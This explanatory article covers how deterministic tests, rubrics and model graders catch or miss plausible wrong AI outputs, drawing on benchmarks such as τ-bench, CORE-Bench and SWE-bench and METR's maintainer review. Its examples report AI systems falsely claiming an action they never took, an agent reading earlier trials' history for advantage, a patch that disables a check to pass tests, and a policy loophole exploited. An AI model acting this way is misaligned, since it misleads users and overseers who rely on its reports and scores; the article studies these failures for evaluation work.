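# Rubrics and deterministic tests for catching plausible but wrong AI outputs

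## What are deterministic tests, rubrics and model graders?

Deterministic tests and rubrics are two ways to check an AI system's work. A deterministic test is code that always gives the same verdict on the same output, such as a unit test on a generated program, a search for a required phrase or a database query. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a person or another AI model decides which of them an output meets. An AI model that does this is called a model grader, and is also commonly called an "LLM judge" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots) or an "autograder".

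Developers run these checks before they release a product, and researchers use them to compare systems. Developers can also use the scores in training by rewarding a model for outputs that pass, and the grader's mistakes can then affect what the model learns.

A plausible wrong answer is well formed, fluent and on topic, but false, incomplete or unfit for its purpose. It is harder to catch than a program crash or an empty answer.

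### The opened headphones

Suppose a shop accepts returns of unopened items within 30 days for a full refund, and opened items within 14 days for store credit only. On day 20, a customer asks the shop's AI assistant whether she can return headphones she has opened. The correct answer is that she is owed neither a refund nor credit, because refunds are only for unopened items and the deadline for returning opened ones passed six days ago.

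The plausible wrong answer is "Good news! You're still inside our 30-day return window, so you'll get a full refund. I've just emailed you a return label."

Much of that reply is true. The shop has a 30-day window, day 20 falls inside it, and returns under that rule get a full refund. But the rule covers only unopened items, so it doesn't apply here. The sentence about the label is a different kind of error because it reports something that never happened. The assistant sent no email and opened no return in the shop's records.

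### Task, trial, transcript and outcome

Most of the working vocabulary appears in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. In the headphones example, the inputs are the customer's question, her order record and the return policy. Success means telling her that nothing is due and leaving the records unchanged. A trial is one attempt at the task. Evaluators usually run several because the same assistant may answer correctly in one trial and wrongly in the next.

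The transcript is the complete record of a trial. It includes the messages, the intermediate results and the tool calls, which are the commands an assistant issues to read a database or send an email. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

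In the headphones trial, the transcript contains the sentence about the label but no call to the email tool. The outcome is an unchanged returns table and an empty outbox. A correct answer would have produced the same outcome, because a customer with nothing due needs no label, so the only harm is the customer's false belief.

A grader is anything that scores part of a trial. One task can have several graders, and one grader can make several checks, which Anthropic calls assertions. Graders can be code or models. In its documentation for a feature it is now retiring, OpenAI lists string checks, text similarity, Python code and scoring by a model as types of grader.

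Terms differ between publications. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item" for a task and "logs" as a synonym for "transcript". Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses "scorer" for a grader, and UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* includes both text-matching and model-based scorers. Researchers often call a grader a "verifier".

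### Graders made of code, models and people

The simplest code grader compares two strings. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that deterministic checks don't have to require an exact match. Code can parse two objects in JSON, a common format for structured data, and treat them as equal even if their fields are in a different order. It can accept a number within a tolerance or run a generated program against unit tests. It can also inspect the outcome or check which tools an agent called.

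The ISO/IEC technical report *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) defines a deterministic system as one that always produces the same outputs and final state from a given set of inputs and a given starting state. The starting state is easy to forget in a grader. If a check reads today's date from the computer's clock to compute whether a customer is still within the 14 days, it passes on day 14 and fails on day 15, even for the same answer. To get a repeatable verdict, the evaluator has to fix the date as well as the answer.

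*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a real test similar to the headphones case. AI agents handle returns, exchanges and cancellations for a simulated shop under a written policy, while a language model plays the customer. The researchers wrote each task so that the policy allows only one correct final state of the database. At the end of a trial, code compares the actual database with that state and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed.

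In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and wants to know how much money each option would save her. The agent passes only if returning the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain the figures "54.04" and "41.64". Each part scores 0 or 1, and the final score is their product, so a failure on either part fails the trial. Yao and colleagues add that passing may not be enough to show that the agent handled the task correctly, because it could break the policy by processing the return without first getting the customer's confirmation and still score 1.

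Some code graders would pass the wrong headphones answer and others would fail it. A check that the reply is non-empty and mentions returns would pass it. A database comparison like the one in τ-bench would also pass it, because the returns table is correct. A search for the forbidden phrase "full refund" would fail it, as would a check that finds the word "emailed" in the reply and then looks for a matching entry in the email log.

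A model grader works from text, typically the original request and the system's response, and often a reference answer, which is a known good answer or set of facts for comparison. The rubric sets out what to look for, and each requirement in it is called a criterion. The rubric is separate from the grader, since a person can apply the same rubric and a model can grade without one, for example by picking the better of two answers.

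A rubric can list criteria to meet or define levels of performance. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied model graders on investment-banking tasks. Each task has 67 to 128 criteria, and the grader marks each one as met or unmet. They contrast these criteria with executable checks, because judging whether a criterion is met often requires inspecting the files, knowing the field and making a qualitative assessment. NAAIMES instead describes a rubric as a set of scoring levels with explicit requirements for each level. Some criteria can also count for more than others. If a criterion is blocking, an output that misses it fails regardless of how well it does on the rest.

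A short rubric for the headphones task might have four criteria:

- The reply tells the customer that neither refund nor credit is due.
- It gives the 14-day limit on opened items as the reason.
- It reports only actions that the assistant took.
- It is courteous.

The wrong answer fails the first three criteria and meets the fourth. To judge the first two correctly, a model grader needs the return policy or a reference answer that contains the relevant rule. To judge the third, it needs the transcript or the email log, because the reply's wording doesn't show that the label does not exist.

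A human grader, such as the shop's returns manager, would look up the order, find an opened box on day 20 and mark the answer wrong. She would catch the missing label only if she also opened the email log. Anthropic treats expert human judgment as the standard for quality but lists cost and slowness as drawbacks. A verdict by qualified people is called a gold label when it is used as the standard for measuring other graders.

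Even qualified people sometimes disagree. Dücker and colleagues had two practicing investment bankers judge 2,464 criteria independently. The bankers agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer resolved the disagreements and corrected other judgments where necessary. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

### False acceptance and false rejection

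A grader that returns pass or fail can make two kinds of error: it can pass an output that should fail (a false acceptance) or fail one that should pass (a false rejection). Each cell of the table has an example from the headphones task.

| | The output should pass | The output should fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader passes it** | Correct acceptance: the database comparison passes a reply explaining that the 14-day limit has run out. | False acceptance: the database comparison passes the reply that offers a refund. |
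| **The grader fails it** | False rejection: the search for "full refund" fails a reply reading "We can't offer a full refund or store credit on these." | Correct rejection: the email-log check fails the reply about a label that nobody sent. |

The search for "full refund" catches the plausible wrong answer, but it also rejects a good answer that contains the same two words. An evaluator who tested the search only on the wrong answer would miss this.

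A table like this with counts in the cells is usually called a confusion matrix. Many authors label the errors "false positive" and "false negative", but they disagree about what counts as positive. Dücker and colleagues treat an unmet criterion as the positive case, so their false positive is good work rejected. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the graders that developers use in training, a false positive is a wrong answer accepted. Anyone who applies one paper's definition to the other gets the errors backwards. The terms "acceptance" and "rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

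A model grader can also make similar numbers of false acceptances and false rejections but at different rates. In one setup, the grader that Dücker and colleagues built made about 115 false acceptances and 111 false rejections in each pass over the banking criteria. Humans had judged 831 criteria unmet and 1,633 met, so the grader accepted about 14% of the criteria it should have failed and rejected about 7% of those it should have passed.

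A model grader may write comments from which the software cannot extract a grade. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect records such items as unscored and leaves them out of the average, but it counts an answer as wrong if the tested model ignores the required format. The documentation gives an example with four items, in which one answer is right, one is wrong, one hits an error during scoring and one gets an unreadable grade. If the run continues after the error, the reported accuracy is 0.5, because only the first two items count.

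### Varying outputs and varying verdicts

"Non-deterministic" can describe the system under test or the grader, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the assistant answers the headphones question ten times and gets it right seven times. The assistant's answers vary, but a deterministic grader would report seven passes and three failures. τ-bench is designed for this situation. Its conversations differ from trial to trial, but the same code checks the database each time.

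Suppose we save one of the three wrong answers and submit it to a model grader ten times. If the grader returns eight "fail" verdicts and two "pass" verdicts, the variation comes from the grader, because the assistant is no longer running. When a model grader scores fresh trials and the average changes between Monday and Tuesday, the assistant, the grader or both may have varied. Regrading stored answers shows how much of the variation comes from the grader.

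Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran this experiment with four model graders, giving each the same comparisons between pairs of answers ten times. The temperature was zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most probable next word. Verdicts still flipped, and how often depended heavily on the grader. On one set of prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini from 13.3% to 2.8%, but that of GPT-4.1-mini only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The remaining flips probably come from the computing service that runs the model, where rounding and the grouping of requests can differ from one call to the next.

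Those graders were mostly choosing between answers. Model graders' verdicts also vary at least a little when they grade against fixed criteria. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged the same responses against the same expert-written criteria eight times, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the criteria.

A model grader can give the same score every time, though. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score student essays, tested eleven of them at temperature zero and found one that was fully deterministic. But the models tended to be consistently wrong, each in its own direction. The database comparison in the headphones example has the same weakness, because it will pass the refund answer every time it runs.

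## Why do ordinary tests miss answers that vary and sound right?

The database comparison passes the refund answer because it checks only the shop's records, and the error is in a sentence. To catch that error, a test needs a procedure for telling right sentences from wrong ones. Software testers call such a procedure a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

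### The oracle problem

Much ordinary code has an easy oracle. A function that squares numbers should return 49 for an input of 7, so the test compares the result with 49. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research since 1978, describes several sources of oracles. A specified oracle comes from a formal description of what the program should do. A derived oracle comes from another source of information, such as the program's previous version. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program, because it checks for faults such as crashes, which are wrong in almost any program. When a tester has none of these, a person has to judge the output.

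Barr and colleagues also define two ideals for an oracle. It is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, an oracle can't be both, though either is easy to achieve alone, since a test that rejects every output is sound and a test that accepts every output is complete.

The refund answer doesn't cause a crash, so an implicit oracle passes it. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) describes the same gap in conventional software, where crash detection works for enormous numbers of inputs but can miss faults in what the output means. Comparing the answer with one from the assistant's previous version doesn't help much either, because that version worded its replies differently and may have made the same mistake. The return policy is a kind of specification, but it only determines what the customer gets, not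 which of the many possible replies tell her so correctly.

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued". One request has many acceptable responses, and these can depend on who is asking. For example, an engineer and a product manager may need different answers to the same question. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that even the people labeling the outputs may disagree about what counts as correct.

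### What four common checks encode

Each of the usual checks replaces "is this answer right?" with a narrower property that code can decide.

An exact-match test passes an answer only if it is identical to a stored reference. Raschka recommends it for answers with one canonical form, such as the labels "positive" and "negative", and would let the tester decide in advance whether "madison" counts as "Madison". Suppose the stored answer for the headphones is "Sorry, you can't get a refund or store credit, because the 14-day limit on opened items has passed." The test correctly rejects the refund answer, but only because it rejects almost everything, including correct answers such as "I'm afraid it's too late, since opened items have to come back within 14 days."

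A pattern match checks whether a reply contains a certain kind of text. A developer who wants replies to cite a time limit might search for a number followed by "-day". The refund answer passes because it contains "30-day". Searching for "14-day" instead would reject that answer but accept "You're past the 14-day limit for store credit, so I'll give you a full refund instead."

A schema check tests the format of the output. Many applications have the model return JSON with fixed fields so that other software can read it. Suppose the shop requires a decision ("refund", "credit" or "none"), the number of days since purchase, and a message to the customer. The assistant returns "refund", 20 and the cheerful message about the return label. The answer passes because all three fields are present and contain allowed values.

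A unit test checks whether a piece of code behaves as expected on chosen inputs. The shop might have a function that calculates refunds, and a test that checks that the refund for an opened item on day 20 is zero. The function can pass all its tests while the assistant still promises a refund, because the assistant entered the box as unopened or never called the function. Unit tests are more useful when the AI's output is itself a program they can run, but they still pass some bad programs and fail some good ones.

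### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "Unfortunately" a 70% chance of opening the headphones reply and "Good" a 30% chance, about three replies in ten will open with "Good". The model bases each new token on the text so far, including the tokens already drawn, so a reply that begins "Good news!" is likely to go on to offer a refund.

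A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that removes the random draw. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

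Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. A test that looked for "Queens, New York" would have failed those eight answers for a correct statement.

The underlying cause of the variation is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a program starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication repeatedly on the same data and got exactly the same result every time. This counts against the popular explanation that answers vary because the many parallel processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order.

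Its explanation is that servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The low-level routines divide up their sums differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. A customer's reply can therefore change with the number of other people using the service.

Such tiny numerical differences matter most when the model's next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they have a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips also change the output. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

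Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, in SGLang, a program for running models. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, which makes the random draws repeatable above temperature zero.

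Repeatable output lets a developer replay a failure and find its cause, but it doesn't make the answer right. If the model's most probable reply offers a refund for the opened headphones, a deterministic server will send that reply every time. Customers also word their questions differently, and each wording is a new input.

### Counting over repeated runs

In ordinary software, a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code is called flaky, and developers usually treat this as a defect in the test. Huo and colleagues point out that tests of AI agents also pass and fail when nobody has changed anything.

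Two measures summarize the results of repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (pass@3) and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3, or 0.75³). With ten trials, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is under 6%. Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a coding tool that proposes several solutions, and pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect a correct answer every time. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k with τ-bench. Even the best agents they tested in 2024 had a pass^8 below 25% on the shop tasks.

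Evaluators must estimate these values from a limited number of trials. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, estimates pass^k as the number of ways to choose k trials from the successful ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all the trials. If an assistant gets the headphones question right in seven of ten trials, the estimate for k = 3 is 35/120, or about 29%. Cubing 0.7 gives 34%, which tends to be too high because it can count the same successful trial more than once.

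The powers of p apply to a single task. An average over many tasks can mislead, because some tasks succeed almost every time and others almost never. For example, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical document that accompanied the model, Anthropic reports a pass@1 of 65.3% and a pass@4 of 72.4% on WebArena, a set of tasks in a web browser. If every task had a 65.3% chance of success, pass@4 would be over 98%, so most of the tasks that failed once must have kept failing. The agent may be unable to do these tasks, or the tests may be rejecting good work. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

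Repetition also helps find rare failures. Suppose the assistant wrongly promises a refund in 5% of its replies to the headphones question. The chance of seeing no such reply in n independent runs is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for ten runs and first falls below 5% at 59. An evaluator therefore needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A failure that occurs in 1% of replies requires 299 runs.

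This works only if the trials are independent. Anthropic warns that files left over from one trial can affect the next, and in some of its own tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier trials. Fifty-nine trials that share leftover files may provide much less information than 59 that each start clean.

The calculation also assumes that the test detects the failure. If it detects only half of the false refund promises, the evaluator needs 119 runs instead of 59. If it detects none, as with the database comparison, no number of runs is enough. All 59 runs would pass, including about three in which the reply promised a refund, and the evaluator would calculate a perfect pass^k.

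### Good answers that failed

Claude Opus 4.5 was also involved in two well-known cases of false rejection. One was in CORE-Bench, which gives an agent a scientific paper's code and data and asks it to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. The model first scored 42%. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed grading bugs and used a less constrained scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools.

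*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* separates the effect of the scaffold from the effect of grading errors. Replacing the benchmark developers' scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. Grading errors therefore account for 17 of the 53 points gained, and the scaffold for the other 36.

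The developers tried to allow for small variations. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a range based on the spread of the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the spread was zero, so tiny rounding differences counted as errors. Anthropic describes a grader that expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". Other tasks were ambiguous, and the model had followed a valid reading that the developers hadn't foreseen. After checking by hand, they marked the model's answers to eight tasks as correct. They removed a ninth task because a dataset it needed was no longer online.

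Nobody noticed most of these bugs when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored around 20%. A test can wrongly reject a good answer only if an agent produces one, so the bugs became visible as the agents improved.

The other case comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer asks an airline's assistant to move his flight. He has a basic economy ticket, and the policy forbids changes to those flights, so the benchmark's expected answer is a refusal. But the policy also lets every passenger change cabin, and Opus 4.5 planned to upgrade him first and then move the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure, even though the policy allows flight changes in the higher cabin.

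Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", and the company's guide to evaluations says it was better for the user. In the more cautious system card, Anthropic says the upgrade led to an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent". An airline that wanted to keep basic economy tickets fixed would mark the answer wrong, as the benchmark did. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every route to a flight change, the model stopped looking for one. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a bad test than CORE-Bench, where the rejected numbers were correct.

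Anthropic also fixed this loophole and several other problems in the airline tasks. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70.0% to 77.4%. The new scores suggest that false rejections had hidden a real difference between the models, although Anthropic was deciding which of its own models' failures were unfair.

### Code that can check varying answers

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that tests with exact expected outputs are often inadequate for language models. Ordinary tests can still catch more than deterministic breaks (faults that appear in the same way on every run), because code can check a mechanical property even when the outputs vary.

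Checking the outcome lets a test accept different ways of completing a task. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to build harder tests for agents, notes that many different sequences of actions can be correct as long as they lead to the same final state. Anthropic recommends grading the result over the steps for a similar reason. Its engineers found that tests requiring specific steps in a set order were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer didn't expect.

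*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that comparing databases eliminates subjectivity from the grading. The comparison itself is objective, but a person still has to choose the target state, and the airline case shows that this choice can be debatable. An outcome check can also pass an assistant that says nothing, as it would in the headphones task. The CORE-Bench developers mention that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

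Numerical answers need a tolerance that suits the task. A tolerance of 0.005 would have accepted "96.12" in the CORE-Bench example, because the answer was correct to two decimal places. A tolerance of 1% would be too loose for money, because it would pass an agent that told τ-bench's water-bottle customer she would save 54.40 when the correct figure is 54.04.

In property-based testing, the tester writes properties that must hold for every input instead of an expected output for each one, and a program generates inputs and looks for violations. For the shop, the program could create thousands of orders with random prices, purchase dates and opened or unopened boxes, then send the assistant a question about each one. The program would check that the assistant never refunds more than the customer paid and never records a refund for an opened item, however it words its replies.

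The shop's policy is precise enough that code can calculate the right decision for every order and compare it with the decision field in the assistant's JSON. This test would catch "refund" in that field for the opened headphones, but it would miss a reply that has "none" in the field and promises a refund in the message.

Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the right answer to each question. Terragni traces it to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. The tester runs the system on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the system again and checks that the output changed, or stayed the same, as it should. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for −7 as for 7, and the tester can check that without knowing the result is 49.

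For the headphones, one such rule is that the decision should change if the box is unopened, because on day 20 an unopened item qualifies for a full refund. An assistant that overlooks the condition of the box will offer a refund in both cases and fail. Another rule is that rewording the question shouldn't change the decision. This rule can't catch an error the assistant makes every time, so the same assistant passes by wrongly promising the refund under both wordings.

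Terragni's group tried 36 of these rules in about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, which are now old models. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real errors. In some false alarms, the change to the input had accidentally altered its meaning. In others, the two answers differed but were both acceptable. The code used a similarity score to decide whether two texts meant the same thing, which made the score part of the oracle, so errors in the score led to wrong test results.

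Rerunning the tests didn't separate real errors from false alarms. In the full study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), most failing cases failed in at least six out of ten reruns, so the failures weren't random. But 21% of real errors and 23% of false alarms failed all ten times. Terragni therefore suggests that teams write five to ten rules for their own product and watch whether the failure rate rises after a change to the model or prompt. A steady level of false alarms has little effect on that comparison.

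A test can also include the limit on the failure rate. Huo and colleagues call for tools that support "distributional assertions", which are claims about a set of runs. A developer could require, for example, that at least 57 of 60 replies leave the records correct. Code can count the passes reliably, but only if there is a mechanical way to decide whether each reply passes.

### What remains out of reach

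Suppose the assistant tells the customer, "I'm sorry, but we never accept opened items." She gets nothing, which is the right decision. The records are unchanged, and the assistant uses no forbidden phrase and doesn't falsely claim to have sent an email. It also correctly offers a refund when the box is unopened. But the reply is false, because the shop accepts opened items for 14 days. A customer who believed it might keep her next unwanted purchase even though she could exchange it for store credit.

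A developer who has seen this reply can write a test that searches for "never accept opened items". The next version may read "Once the seal is broken, it's yours", and the search will miss it. τ-bench's agents must get the customer's confirmation before they process a return, and this is hard to test for the same reason. Code can check that the customer sent a message before the agent changed the database, but whether "I suppose so, if that's the only option" gives permission depends on what the customer meant.

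In both cases, a written rule settles the matter once someone has read the text. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal (2026) suggest asking what one would point to in defense of any verdict from a language model. For the false statement about opened items, one would point to the return policy. There may be no such document for an AI-written market report that leaves out a competitor, and Anthropic notes that experts can disagree about whether research is comprehensive. A developer who wants to test for completeness first has to decide what the report must contain.

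## How often do tests pass bad AI work or reject good work?

The best counts of both errors come from programming, because researchers can run a submission against more tests or show it to the people who maintain the code. Most of the evidence comes from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks.

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request filed with an open-source software project. The AI agent gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue. The benchmark then runs unit tests that the agent never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. The others already passed and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

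The human developer who fixed the issue wrote the tests to check their own solution, and the benchmark uses them to judge all other solutions. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tests. Its engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then quoted SWE-bench Verified scores in most of their model announcements.

### Accepted patches that fail other tests

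Wang, Pradel and Liu examined every patch by three coding agents that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025, for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026). The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developer changed while fixing the issue. The researchers also ran all the project's other test files.

| Agent | Accepted patches | Accepted patches that failed the full suite | Original score | Corrected score |
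|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

They ignored failures over coding conventions, such as spaces at the end of a line, and reran the relevant tests 20 times on the human fix to remove flaky ones. One of the failures was in Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked for session data to be encoded in an older format. CodeStory's patch encoded the data in a way that Django's existing decoder for that format couldn't handle. A test of the decoder caught the fault, but the benchmark doesn't run the file containing that test.

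The percentages in the table are shares of the accepted patches, not the share of bad work that gets through. The benchmark failed CodeStory on the other 189 tasks. If all of those failures were deserved, CodeStory had no correct patch for 215 tasks, and the benchmark accepted its patches for 26 of them, or 12%.

A patch can also pass the full suite and still be wrong. To find such patches, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write new tests that give different results for the agent's patch and the human fix. It found at least one such test for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

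In one example, the algebra library SymPy correctly rejected points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. The human developer corrected the check. CodeStory's agent instead turned the check off in that mode, which made ordinary points work again and passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff then generated a test that tries to create a point with imaginary coordinates in that mode, and the agent's patch allows it when the human fix does not.

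A patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be correct, since two correct programs can handle a meaningless input differently. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Eleven of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something unrelated, and six fixed it only for some inputs.

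From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which raises the agents' scores by a little over six points. The estimate treats all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about what the software should do, and more testing wouldn't reduce it.

The errors can also distort comparisons between agents. LearnByInteract scored 7.2 points higher than OpenHands, but more of its patches behaved differently from the human fix. Discarding all such patches, including the harmless ones, would shrink the lead to 2.2 points.

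### What maintainers would merge

A software project needs more than working code. Developers submit a patch as a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for changes. In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a study comparing the benchmark's results with maintainers' decisions.

METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The study covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would on a real submission, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

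Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

METR used that figure to adjust the agents' scores:

adjusted score = share of issues with a patch the maintainers would merge ÷ 0.68

If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%. A model whose patches they would merge as often as the human ones would score 100%. The benchmark's own scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

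The adjusted score averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7), and the gap is 34.9 points without the adjustment. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, so even the 24.2-point gap is a large part of their score. METR's summary is that roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests were unfit to merge.

The standard error is too small in one respect, because METR treats the 68% acceptance rate as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. At those two values, the formula gives gaps of about 18 and 30 points, which are both still substantial.

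The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue, had bugs, or broke unrelated code. These are clear false acceptances, since the tests were meant to catch such faults. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Whether those count as false acceptances depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The tests never checked style, so they worked as intended, but someone who reads a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of issues" would misjudge how much work remains.

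The mix of reasons for rejection changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

To check whether the maintainers were just being fussy about details, METR had them rate each patch's progress toward being mergeable and counted any patch above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches reached that level, so the threshold was fairly lenient. The agents' scores were still about half their benchmark scores.

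The study provides much less evidence on false rejections. METR's main analysis assumes that there are none, so a patch that fails the tests counts as one the maintainers would refuse. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). Correcting the results for this rate barely changes them. But METR didn't choose those patches at random, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

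#### Is the gap growing?

The benchmark scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' approval rate. METR calls this only weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and the trend is based on just five models.

The difference also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend was reversed in scikit-learn. The gap itself appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

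METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot.

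#### What the maintainers' review left out

The agents had one attempt at each issue, while human contributors normally revise their patches after reading the maintainer's comments, as many in the study could. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems.

The maintainers also reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automated tests and style checks that usually run on every pull request. METR couldn't run these on old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. Some maintainers may have recognized the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

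The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the results measure how well these tests graded the agents of that period. A model that writes cleaner code would narrow the gap even if the tests stayed the same.

### A pilot with four passing submissions

In an August 2025 pilot, METR researchers reviewed 15 AI submissions and found that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the pilot found just four cases in which tests passed work that wasn't ready to merge.

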